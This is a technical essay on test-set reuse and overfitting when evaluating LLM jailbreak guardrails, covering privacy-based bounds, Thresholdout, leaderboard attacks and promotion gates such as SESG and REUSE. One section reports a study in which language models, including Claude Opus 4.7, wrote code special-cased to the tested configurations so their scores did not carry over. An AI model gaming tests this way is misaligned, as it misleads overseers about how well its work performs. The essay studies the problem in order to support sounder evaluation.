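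This prevents overfitting because of how little one prompt can affect the result. If a hidden prompt were swapped with a fresh one from the same population before the work started, privacy means that the probability of ending up with any particular guard would change by at most a factor of *e*^γ. The final guard therefore can't be much better on the hidden prompt than on the fresh one. With γ = 0.05, a guard with an ASR of 20% on the population would have an expected ASR of at least 19% on the hidden set. This bound covers only the average over possible test sets, but Dwork and colleagues prove versions that hold with high probability, and Bassily and colleagues simplify and strengthen them.

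We can also see roughly how many questions a test set can support. Replacing one prompt changes a score by at most 1/*n*. If the noise is about as large as the error we are willing to accept, ε, each score adds about 1/(*n*ε) to γ. The simplest way to combine *k* scores is to add up these amounts, but a more careful analysis shows that the total grows only like √*k*/(*n*ε). For the overfitting to stay below ε as well, we need √*k*/(*n*ε) ≤ ε, or

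*n* ≥ √*k*/ε²,

ignoring constants and logarithms. Bassily and colleagues prove this rate, improving on the √*k*/ε^2.5 of Dwork and colleagues. Going from one question to 10,000 then requires about 100 times as many items, compared with 10,000 times for exact averages.

Slower methods can answer far more questions. The sample size they need grows with the logarithm of *k* and with the square root of the logarithm of the number of possible items. *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (Lyu and Talwar, 2024) shows that this is close to the best possible for methods whose answers are accurate for both the sample and the population. But the running time grows with the number of possible items. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so these methods are too slow for guardrails.

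### Thresholdout

A developer often needs only a warning when a guard does worse on hidden prompts than on the developer's own. *Thresholdout*, the reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues, takes advantage of this. It has access to a training set, which the analyst can also see, and a holdout, which the analyst can't. It also has a threshold and a budget. For each question, it does the following:

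1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than the threshold plus some random noise, it returns the training average.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added, and takes one unit from the budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points and a guard blocks 97% of the developer's own attacks. If it blocks 96% of the hidden ones, Thresholdout will probably return 97%, so the developer learns only that the two rates are close. If it blocks 80% of the hidden ones, the developer receives a figure near 80% and the budget falls by one. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size.

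Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with nothing to learn. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 examples, and each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label set by coin flip. The analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier's reported accuracy was over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the classifier showed almost no overfitting. When 20 of the attributes were weakly correlated with the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

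The proven guarantee needs much more data than the experiment used. For 200 questions, a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the constants in the theorem require about six million holdout items. Using a fresh test set for every question would take only about 360,000 items in total. Dwork and colleagues used less noise in their experiment, drawn from a different distribution, and they note that the values from the proof are "not intended for direct application". Thresholdout is promising in practice, but researchers can't rely on its theorem for a test with 1,000 prompts.

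### How many questions any method can answer

Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient method can use a test set of *n* examples to answer more than roughly *n*³ adaptive questions accurately. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

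The analyst knows the population but not which items are in the hidden sample. The questions come from a fingerprinting code, a technique for tracing pirated films. A publisher marks each copy differently so that it can trace even a pirated version spliced together from several copies. Here the hidden items correspond to the copies, and the answers correspond to the pirated version. Encryption keeps the answering method from learning how a question applies to items outside its sample. After about *n*² answers, the analyst can identify one hidden item. The analyst leaves that item out of later questions and repeats the process to identify almost the whole sample. The analyst can then easily write a question for which the sample gives a badly misleading answer.

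*Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit on how many questions can be answered accurately from *n* test items to about *n*², using a code that adjusts its questions to earlier answers. Adding noise to the answers nearly reaches this limit, so no efficient method can do much better against every possible analyst. For items with enough attributes, the limit also holds for methods with unlimited computing power.

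The *n*² limit can seem too generous because it leaves out the required accuracy. For 1,000 items and a tolerance of 10 points, the rate *n* = √*k*/ε² gives *k* = 100 questions, not a million, before including constants and logarithms. However, the proofs assume an analyst who knows the population and is trying to defeat the test, so the results limit what a testing method can guarantee for every analyst but don't predict how quickly an ordinary development team will overfit.

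*Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the strongest guarantee requires random noise. Without it, an analyst with unlimited computing power can defeat any method after roughly *n* log *n* questions. Against analysts with realistic computing power, a method can generate noise-like answers from the data itself, if secure pseudorandom generators exist.

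### When the guardrail reads the test

This theory applies fairly well to a team that submits frozen versions of a guard and sees only scores. The team's margin of error grows with the amount of feedback it receives. Scores for each attack family help it find weaknesses, but one set of ten counts as 67 bits of feedback, compared with 10 for a single overall score. Most designers probably stay far from the worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, found little serious overfitting in more than a hundred competitions. Software that revises a guard automatically could come closer to the worst case.

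The assumption of independent items is harder to meet. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, ten from each of 100 templates, and prompts from the same template always succeed or fail together. The test then has only 100 independent items, so the margin after 10 bits of feedback is 23 points instead of 7. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2025 result that, under natural conditions, correlated data can support only about *n* adaptive questions instead of *n*², even with random noise.

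The theory's guarantees don't cover guardrails that learn from the test prompts themselves. Thresholdout and the noisy-answer methods assume that the analyst has access to the hidden items only through the answers, but a memory that stores attacks has their full text. For a test with 1,000 items, the bit-counting formula gives a margin of 100 points, which guarantees nothing, once the feedback reaches about 2,900 bits. That is 360 characters of plain text, and one stored jailbreak can be that long. Storing a single prompt word for word would change the score by only 0.1 points, so the test might still be nearly accurate without the guarantee. Adding noise to the final score wouldn't help, because the guard has already learned from the prompts.

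Removing the stored prompts and scoring the guard on the rest can make its score too high. Many guards store the attacks that got past them, so the remaining attacks are mostly ones the guard could already block. To avoid this, the tester has to divide the prompts into learning and test sets before the guard is run on any of them.

In principle, an adaptive guard's learning could be differentially private, and the guarantees would apply to the guard. But this conflicts with the reason for using an adaptive guard. Suppose a guard has zero probability of writing a rule against a certain template until it sees an example. Under the strict definition of differential privacy, one example can multiply that probability by at most *e*^γ, so it stays at zero. Hu and Hooi's memory and AdaptiveGuard can both learn an attack from one or two examples, so they must depend heavily on individual prompts.

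The Ladder was built for competitions in which everyone can see the test inputs and only the labels are secret. A safety benchmark made up entirely of attacks has no secret labels, since the right response to every prompt is to block it. Anyone with the prompts could write a guard that blocks exactly those and scores 100%. The organizers would have to keep the prompts secret too, and run each guard on a system that neither the guard's memory nor its logs can leave.

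Thresholdout would be a poor fit for a guard that stores its training attacks, even with a properly hidden holdout. Such a guard blocks nearly all the attacks it has stored, so its training score would often be well above its holdout score. Each time the gap exceeded the threshold, the query would use part of the budget.

All of these methods keep a frozen score close to its true value only for the population that supplied the hidden prompts. A protected score on known attack families still doesn't estimate the score on new ones. Even on a perfectly protected set of PAP prompts, Membrane's ASR after it had learned PAP would have been less than half its ASR on HarmBench when PAP was new to it.

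## Why have ordinary benchmarks survived reuse, and does that carry over to safety benchmarks?

Researchers have tuned image classifiers on the same test images for about a decade, and the progress they measured was mostly real, even though in theory a few hundred adaptive questions can ruin a test of a thousand items. Some of the reasons these tests held up also apply to guardrails, but several do not.

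### Fresh images and private scores

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) checked for overfitting to two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by retesting a decade's worth of models on new test sets. These sets contained new pictures from the original sources, chosen by the original selection procedure.

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet test. Later models lost less than earlier ones, whereas overfitting should have made them lose the most, because their designers had seen more test results. Each additional point on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and each additional point on ImageNet to 1.1. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

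Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test that differed in how often human labelers had agreed that a picture matched its label. Average accuracy varied by 14 points across the three, and on the easiest it was about 2 points higher than on the original test. The experiment can't rule out a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new images by the same number of points.

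The drop in accuracy matters for safety whatever its cause. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% on the old test to 95.5% on the new one, so its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. Image researchers mainly want to know which model is better, and they could still learn that from the old test, but someone deploying a guardrail also needs to know how many attacks will get through.

Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison because Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public scores during the competition, and the private scores decide the winner. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions. The four accuracy competitions they examined most closely drew up to 35,000 submissions each, and even among the top tenth of submissions the systematic gaps were only about 1 point. One speech-recognition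 contest had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test examples, yet its top submissions did slightly better on the private part. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also reports that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

Five of the 34 competitions scored on accuracy had larger gaps. One had not split its data at random, and three had a public or private part with 209 examples or fewer. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test that many people will reuse.

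### Why reuse did so little harm

One explanation is that competing models make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, the two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. When two models succeed on nearly the same images, an unusually easy sample raises both scores by nearly the same amount, so testing the second model adds little risk of a new misleading result. Mania and colleagues calculate that this similarity lets ImageNet support about four times as many evaluations of models chosen in advance, at the same margin of error.

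The same reasoning applies to two versions of a guard. If they differ in correctness on 2% of 1,000 prompts, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation due to chance of at most √(0.02/1,000) = 0.45 points. For two guards that are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, that standard deviation is 1.3 points.

A second explanation is the number of possible answers. A random guess between two classes is right half the time, so its score carries some information about every label. With 1,000 classes, a random guess is nearly always wrong, so its score carries much less. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that the number of queries needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. The paper's best attack on ImageNet started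 from a good model, chose among the model's top guesses for each image, and gained about 3 points after 5,000 queries. A guardrail that only blocks or allows has two classes, so it gets the least protection from this effect.

A good guard has some protection because it already classifies most prompts confidently. Suppose it correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 mixed prompts and guesses on the other 100, for a true error rate of 5%. If an analyst applies the voting trick to those 100 prompts, 20 random lists inflate the overall score by about 1.4 points, compared with 4.5 points if the guard were guessing on all 1,000. But 1.4 points is still enough to make a 5% error rate look like 3.6%.

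A third explanation is how developers behave. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who respond mainly to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves. In a related result, *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) proves better guarantees for analysts whose next question depends only in a limited way on earlier answers than for analysts who use those answers to bias the result as much as possible.

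### Can a few words reproduce the result?

Successful solutions may also be simple enough to describe briefly. A short description can't carry much information about particular test items, so a solution that fits into one is unlikely to depend on them. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this idea with AI agents that do machine-learning research. Unlike a human researcher, an agent can start again with no memory of earlier results.

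The experiment used three agents, all running Claude Opus. An explorer trained models for up to several hundred rounds and received a validation score for each one. A compressor then read the explorer's record and summarized the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A reproducer received the summary and the training data, but not the explorer's code or the validation set, and tried to build an equally good model.

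Across eight datasets, the explorers set new validation records at 41 points. With 32-token summaries, the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's result or beat it at 38 of them. With an empty summary, they only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries conveyed something useful. In a separate language-modeling run, performance held up with 16 tokens but dropped sharply with 8.

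Bertran and colleagues also limited the explorer's feedback to one bit after each attempt, indicating whether the new model beat the best so far. On all eight datasets, this explorer did as well as the one with full scores, or slightly better. With at most 50 attempts and 7 improvements, the feedback can take about 14 million forms by the last improvement. On 5,000 validation examples, that gives a margin of error of 4.7 points.

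They then tried to make the method fail by giving explorers direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximize the validation score, whatever it took. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. Reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match any of those 38 results. They also fell short at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, which would have been false alarms.

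The results support the idea that useful strategies are short, but a successful reproduction proves little by itself. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the worst-case margin for a 32-token summary is about 20 points. The guarantee also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. And if the agents had seen validation data during pretraining, they could use information that wasn't in the summary. Bertran and colleagues consider this unlikely but can't rule it out.

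### When many submissions can be the best

Responding only to clear improvements works well when a benchmark has one score to improve. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that it can stop working when there are several criteria.

Suppose a team submits three guards in turn. The first has an ASR of 2% and an FRR of 20%, the second has 8% for both, and the third has an ASR of 20% and an FRR of 2%. On a leaderboard that averages the two rates, the second guard sets a record, and the team learns nothing from submitting the third because it doesn't beat that record. But a user who cares only about attacks would prefer the first guard, and one who cares only about false refusals would prefer the third. To be useful to all these users, a leaderboard has to provide information about all three guards.

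Allouah and Duchi study a leaderboard that reports the best result so far under any weighting of the criteria. For a fixed number of criteria and a fixed accuracy, the test size needed for *k* submissions grows like log *k*, as it does for a single score. But it also grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it is on the order of √*k*, the size needed to answer arbitrary adaptive questions. About log *k* criteria are enough to reach that size. For 1,000 submissions, that is roughly 7 criteria using the natural logarithm, though the theorem leaves out a constant, so the threshold isn't exact. A test of that size can be necessary even if the leaderboard only names an approximate winner.

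The Ladder works less well with several criteria because more submissions can set records. It relies on a single score allowing only a limited number of records. With several criteria, a submission can set a record under one weighting without improving on the records under other weightings, and the possible number of records grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. They chose two good models and created thousands of random routers, each sending some questions to one model and the rest to the other. They submitted the routers, used the feedback to decide which to keep, and combined those into a final router by majority vote.

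The attacker received one of two kinds of feedback. With a single score, the attacker saw a result only when a router set a new overall record. With Pareto feedback, the attacker saw a router's scores on every task, unless some earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. The table gives the 90th percentile, across 250 trials, of each trial's largest gap between the best published score and the best score on held-out questions. A false winner is a final router that beat all the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

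| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Gap in points, Pareto / single score | False winners, Pareto / single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.4 / 3.9 | 93% / 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.5 / 7.2 | 88% / 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 99% / 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.9 / 3.5 | 100% / 61% |
| Average | | | 8.4 / 4.1 | 95% / 49% |

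The mechanism is clearest on HELM Lite. Of about 32,000 random routers, nearly 13,000 per trial produced Pareto feedback, but almost none set a record on the single score, so the attacker who saw only that score had very little information to use.

Both gaps include some ordinary sampling error, because each trial also scored the real models on the same small sets of questions. The difference of about 4 points between the two averages is therefore a better estimate of the effect of richer feedback than the full 8.4. The attack was deliberate, and no ordinary team develops a model by submitting thousands of random mixtures. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in normal development.

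### Code that fits the test without being asked to

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) found overfitting that nobody was trying to cause. Three language models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, rewrote graphics-chip programs to run faster. After each attempt, a test program measured speed and correctness on a few configurations, such as particular input sizes, and reported the results for each one. The search kept a new version only if it improved the overall score. Gallego then tested the final program on a configuration the search had never used.

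In 53 runs, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original on the tested configurations. In 16 of these (30%), the gain did not carry over to the held-out configuration. Gallego examined all 16. Nine programs were tuned to the tested configurations at the expense of others, two gave wrong answers outside the tested configurations, and three used strategies that suited only the tested data. The last two were harmless, because the hardware left no room for improvement on the held-out configuration.

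In one cryptographic task, every tested configuration set a parameter called the degree to 2. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a special fast path for degree 2, which made the program 8.1 times faster in the test. At degree 3, the new program was 10% slower than the original. The instructions had prohibited fixing such values at compile time, and Claude complied by having the program read the degree as it ran and check whether it was 2.

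Three task descriptions accidentally disclosed the held-out configuration, and some models wrote special code for it. Those programs passed the final test and counted as successes, so the 30% figure understates the problem. When Gallego removed the disclosures and repeated the searches, all four cases of special code that depended on them disappeared. The study used one type of chip and one search per combination of model and task, so the exact rates are uncertain.

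Bertran and colleagues' agents also made many attempts, but they did not overfit under ordinary conditions. The difference is most likely due to the number of independent test cases. The agents' validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, while a typical search in Gallego's study used about three configurations, which the program could identify as it ran. With so few cases, even a short solution can overfit, because a check for degree 2 takes only a few tokens. Gallego calculates that, after ten rounds of one-bit feedback, a margin of a tenth of the score range would require about 530 configurations.

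### What carries over to guardrails

Safety benchmarks usually report many scores. Qi and colleagues' tests of DARWIN-Guard give each version nine results on harmful prompts and eight on harmless ones. Lowering ASR also tends to raise FRR, so a strict guard can be best for one operator and a lenient guard for another. Allouah and Duchi's attack works under these conditions, though a team that compares a dozen versions is far from submitting thousands.

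When developers read the attacks that got through, or a guard stores them, the feedback also contains more information than a score. Bertran and colleagues' agents overfitted when they could train on the validation examples, and a guard that learns from its test prompts does something similar.

Safety tests are small, too. Membrane's had 320 and 176 harmful requests, far below the 10,000 examples Roelofs and colleagues suggest. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, had by 2024 reported about 10,000 scores on one private set of 100 tasks and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Restricting feedback may not be enough for such small sets. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the sample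 is small.

There is little direct evidence on whether guardrail rankings survive a change of prompts, as image classifier rankings survived a change of images. The drops Young measured varied far more between guardrails than the ImageNet drops did between models. But Recht and colleagues tried to match the original images, while Young did not try to match the style of the public prompts.

Two features of guardrails make overfitting less likely. First, some guardrails learn broad rules. Hu and Hooi's memory holds at most four rules per kind of wrapper, which is too few to store the answers to 520 separate prompts. A rule that blocks hundreds of those prompts should also work on new ones with the same wrapper.

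The second is that successive versions often share a base model. Sangfor's versions do, and their training data also overlaps. Such versions probably make the same decision on most prompts, which would make comparisons between them more reliable. The benefit is smaller for the attack that prompted an update, because the update is meant to change the guard's decisions on that attack. If two versions differ mainly on 30 prompts from one family, the comparison depends on those 30, however many other prompts the benchmark contains.

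Neither feature helps much with claims about new attack families. The independent test cases for those claims are the families, as the configurations were in Gallego's study and the seven people were in the Kaggle competition. Even if ten families were a random sample of all future ones, a single test on them with no reuse would have a worst-case margin of 43 points.

Withholding an attack family from the guard helps only if the designers can't guess which one it is. In Gallego's study, a model wrote special code for a standard hash length without being told to, presumably because it knew the standard. Anyone who builds guardrails knows Base64 and PAIR just as well.

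## Can one fixed test set approve many updates of a guardrail?

A promotion gate is a rule that lets an updated guardrail replace the old one only if it passes a test. Good test prompts are expensive to collect, so a team that updates its guardrail every few weeks would like to reuse them. This is safe if the test reveals only whether an update passed, the passing standard allows for all earlier decisions, and the guardrail never learns from the test prompts. However, the test can then no longer confirm small improvements.

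### A gate in production

In August 2026, Ming and colleagues described a working gate in detail. Their system, SESG, updated Sangfor's guardrail six times, each time to address one threat that had been getting past it. Three of the threats were jailbreak methods, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese, and three were kinds of harmful content, such as coaching people to gamble. To ship, an update had to reach an F1 of 95 on its own threat and lose at most 5 points on any earlier one.

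All six updates passed. On the threat that prompted each update, average F1 rose from 63.9 before the update to 98.1 after it. The score before the update is close to a new-family score, because the guard had not yet trained on that threat. Learning earlier threats helped only modestly with later ones. On the last five threats, the original guard averaged 55.4, and the versions that had learned all the previous threats averaged 62.1.

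Ming and colleagues don't say whether the gate and the published results use the same prompts. Their appendix describes nine test sets, six from production traffic and three from published attacks, but no separate set for the gate. They also compare the published scores with the gate's threshold. For example, they write that a corrective training stage lifted the classical-Chinese score from 92.65 to 96.65, "past the deploy bar". The test prompts stayed out of the training data, but the gate most likely used them too, so Ming and colleagues would have relied on their scores to decide whether to continue training.

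### What the threshold does to the score

The 95-point threshold biases published scores upward, as a rule to stop training at a target score would, because it keeps lucky results and removes unlucky ones. SESG's smallest test has 128 harmful and 56 harmless prompts, so an F1 near 95 has a standard error of about 1.5 points. A guard with a true F1 of 94 would reach 95 about a quarter of the time, and its passing scores would average 95.9.

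The bias is small for a guard whose true score is well above the threshold, because nearly all its results pass. SESG's six passing scores ranged from 96.65 to 99.21. The lowest came from a test with 1,937 prompts, which has a standard error of only about 0.4 points. The threshold therefore probably inflated the published scores very little.

Other choices could have mattered more. The six published threats come from a group of 15. SESG failed to handle only one of the 15, an attack in a low-resource language, and that one is not among the six. Ming and colleagues also used two of the test sets to compare four ways of choosing training examples. The method they adopted scored highest on one test set and within 0.02 points of the highest on the other.

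The way the test prompts were collected also favors the updates. The paper describes the production sets as harmful prompts that the guardrail let through and harmless ones that it blocked. This can't be true of every prompt, since the original guardrail caught 152 of the 357 harmful gambling prompts. But to the extent that it is true, the test contains an unusually large share of the original guardrail's mistakes, which makes that version's score too low.

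### A check on attacks from outside

For the three jailbreak methods, Ming and colleagues also tested the guard on attacks from published research. They took one set from the attack's creators and generated the other two by following the published methods. None of these prompts came from Sangfor's traffic. The table compares the final version's F1 on both sources and converts the scores on published attacks into the share of attacks missed.

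| Jailbreak method | F1, production traffic | F1, published attack | Missed by original guard | Missed by final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese (CC-BOS) | 96.2 | 94.0 | 40% | 11% |
| Role play (DeepInception) | 97.9 | 97.1 | 30% | 6% |
| Mathematical notation (LogicBreak) | 97.0 | 92.4 | 44% | 14% |

F1 can be converted to the share of attacks caught, *R*, because the published-attack sets contain only harmful prompts. False positives are therefore impossible, so precision is always 100% and F1 equals 2*R*/(1 + *R*). An F1 of 92.4 means that one LogicBreak attack in seven got through, even though the score is only 4.6 points below 97.0.

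The large drop in missed attacks is good evidence that the guard learned the attack methods and not just quirks of Sangfor's traffic. It supports claims about known attack families from a new source. These sets don't measure false refusals, since a guard that blocked everything would score 100 on them. The three kinds of harmful content have no outside test.

### Losing a little with every update

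SESG compares each update only with the version just before it. Five later updates could each lower the classical-Chinese score by 5 points, taking it from 96.65 to below 72 without any update failing the gate.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies this problem in medical software. It calls the problem "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the last and still pass a test of being "not much worse". In the paper's simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval rules. Rules that limited the rate of bad approvals over time kept it under control and still approved most of the useful changes. Those rules test each change on newly collected data, so they don't solve the problem of a fixed test set.

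Bio-creep did not occur in SESG. The classical-Chinese score stayed between 95.2 and 96.7 through all six versions, probably because SESG trains each version on the examples kept from every earlier round. A gate could rule out the problem by comparing each update's score on a threat with the best score any earlier version reached on it.

### Why hiding the scores is not enough

Even a gate that outputs only "approved" or "denied" can reveal too much about its test set. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a simulation that started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. A simulated developer proposed 50 changes, and the gate tested each one on the same 100 cases. The gate had a 10% chance of wrongly approving any single change chosen in advance. Whenever it approved a change, the developer went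 further in the same direction.

In 75% of the runs, the gate approved at least one harmful change. The researchers measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of cases. By the end, AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average, although the gate's results implied that it had risen by at least 0.02.

The solution is to consider every sequence of decisions the gate could have made. With two possible answers per round, 50 rounds form a tree of 2⁵⁰ − 1 possible tests. A developer who sees only the decisions can only follow one path through this tree, however they adapt. Limiting the chance of any wrong approval across the whole tree to 10% therefore limits it to at most 10% on that path. Feng and colleagues tested several gates built this way, and all of them kept the error rate to 10%.

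### REUSE step by step

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply the same idea to AI systems that improve themselves. Their gate, REUSE, published in September 2026, works as follows:

1. Before the first update, the team draws an evaluation set of *n* prompts at random from the population it cares about. It keeps these prompts apart from the development data, which it can use freely.
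2. In each round, the team proposes *K* candidate updates, using only the development data and the gate's earlier decisions.
3. The gate runs each candidate and the current version on the same *n* prompts. A win is a prompt that only the candidate gets right, and a loss is one that only the current version gets right.
4. The gate applies a sign test. If the candidate is no better than the current version, each disagreement has at most a 50% chance of being a win. The *p*-value is therefore the chance of getting at least that many wins from fair coin flips.
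5. A candidate passes if its *p*-value is small enough. If several pass, the gate promotes the one with the largest measured improvement. The team learns only which candidate won, if any.

How small the *p*-value must be depends on an error budget. Suppose the team accepts a probability α of ever promoting an update that isn't an improvement. In round *t*, after *p* earlier promotions, the budget for each candidate is

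δ = α / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p*+1)].

C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to place *p* promotions among the *t* − 1 earlier rounds. Each promotion could have gone to any of *K* candidates, which gives a factor of *K*^*p*, and the gate is now testing *K* more. The other two factors divide α among all possible rounds and all possible numbers of promotions. The shares total no more than α because the fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1.

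For any one history of decisions, the development data and that history determine the next candidates, with no further use of the evaluation set. Each test in the tree is therefore an ordinary valid test, and the budgets of all the tests add up to at most α. So with probability at least 1 − α, every update that REUSE promotes is better than the version it replaces.

### The sixth update in a row

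Suppose α is 0.05, the team proposes one candidate per round, and the gate has approved all five updates so far. For the sixth, *t* = 6 and *p* = 5, so the budget is 0.05/(42 × 42), or about 0.000028. By default, REUSE allocates half of this to the sign test and half to a lower limit on the size of the improvement.

Sun and colleagues estimate the smallest improvement that the gate can reliably detect as √(2*d* ln(2/δ)/*n*), where *d* is the share of the *n* prompts on which the two versions disagree. With 1,000 prompts, 20% disagreement and ln(2/δ) = 11.16, this is about 6.7 percentage points.

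The formula is an approximation for large tests. With 200 disagreements, the exact test requires the update to win at least 130 and lose at most 70, a measured gain of at least 6.0 points. An update with a true gain of 6.7 points would pass about 70% of the time. A 95% chance of passing would require a true gain of about 8 points. A single test at the 5% level on fresh prompts would require only 113 wins and 87 losses.

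Small changes are even harder to confirm. By the same formula, detecting a gain of 2 points at the same level of disagreement takes about 11,000 prompts. If the versions disagreed on only 16 of the 1,000 prompts, the update couldn't pass even by doing better on all 16, because the probability of 16 heads in a row is about 0.000015, which is above the sign test's half of the budget, 0.000014.

The gate can detect smaller gains if the team chooses among candidates on the development data first. If the team had sent eight candidates to the gate in every round, the smallest detectable gain in the sixth round would be 9.7 points. Sending only the one chosen on development data keeps it at 6.7 points.

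### What happened in the live experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on an ordinary classification task, not on guardrails. The small language model Qwen2.5-7B proposed changes to a program that identifies the type of forest cover from data about the land. They ran each gate 30 times with an evaluation set of 2,000 examples. Each run had 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round. They used another 50,000 examples, which no gate used, to check whether each promoted change was a real improvement.

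| Gate | Promotions | False promotions | Final improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, starting from one of the best earlier versions (Elite) | 429 | 89 (20.7%) | 6.72 points |
| Highest score, starting from the current version | 390 | 75 (19.2%) | 7.04 points |
| 5% test for each candidate | 193 | 4 (2.1%) | 6.45 points |
| 5% split evenly over 1,600 tests | 38 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 points |

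REUSE also made no false promotions with 10,000 evaluation examples, or in 317 promotions under various error budgets. To check that the test itself mattered, the researchers let weaker candidates reach the gate. REUSE then made 47 promotions, none false. When they removed the test and promoted every submitted candidate, 6 false promotions occurred in 10 runs.

The gate that tested each candidate at the 5% level is a simplified version of the one in *PACE* (2026), which limits the chance of error in each decision but not over a whole run. If 200 useless updates each faced a 5% test, about ten would pass. The simplified gate made four false promotions in the experiment, but the original might make more or fewer.

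The table also shows that false promotions did little lasting damage here. Promoting the highest-scoring change led to nearly the same final performance as REUSE, because the bad updates were only slightly harmful and later ones made up for them. The experiment supports trusting each REUSE promotion, but it doesn't show that REUSE produces a better final system. Each promotion matters more for a guardrail because a bad update can let attacks through until someone replaces it.

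REUSE's large advantage over the evenly split error budget probably comes from how it used the development data. In the main experiment, the program collected changes in a draft and sent the draft to the gate only about four times per run. When Sun and colleagues instead tested one change in every round, REUSE made 30 promotions in 30 runs, compared with 38 under the even split. Saving up changes until they amount to a large improvement seems to matter more than the exact budget formula.

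REUSE can also give a guaranteed minimum for the total improvement, but this minimum is very conservative. In ten runs with 2,000 examples, it averaged 0.74 points, while the actual improvement was 6.38.

### What the gate can't promise about a guardrail

The guarantee holds only if the team learns nothing from the evaluation set except the decisions. A guard that stores the attacks it missed during the test breaks this condition, and so does an engineer who reads those attacks before designing the next update. SESG comes fairly close to meeting the condition. Ming and colleagues describe an automatic loop in which the score only determines whether to deploy the update, correct it or generate new data, but the developers can see the full scores.

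The evaluation set must also be independent of the starting version. SESG's sets probably aren't, because they include prompts selected for having been misclassified by the guardrail. On the gambling test, the original guardrail made 276 errors on 756 prompts and the fourth update made 10. That difference would easily pass REUSE's sign test, but the *p*-value would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

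REUSE certifies improvement only on the population that supplied its prompts. In SESG's fifth update, a corrective training stage raised the score on all five threats the guard had learned, but lowered F1 from 73.2 to 68.7 on the mathematical-notation attack, which the guard had not yet learned. A gate that tests only known threats would approve this change without detecting the loss, even if it used REUSE with those prompts.

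An update can also raise the average score while lowering an important component of it. If most of the evaluation prompts are attacks, a guard can raise its average by blocking everything suspicious, even if it then refuses more harmless requests. REUSE tests a single score, and Sun and colleagues leave controlling several measures to future work.

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that edit their own instructions. Its gate also compares two versions on the same items, but it can count each loss more heavily than each win. If a loss counts double, an update must win more than two-thirds of the disagreements. The update in the earlier example, with 130 wins and 70 losses, would then fail because it won only 65%. The gate also limits the share of previously correct answers that an update may break.

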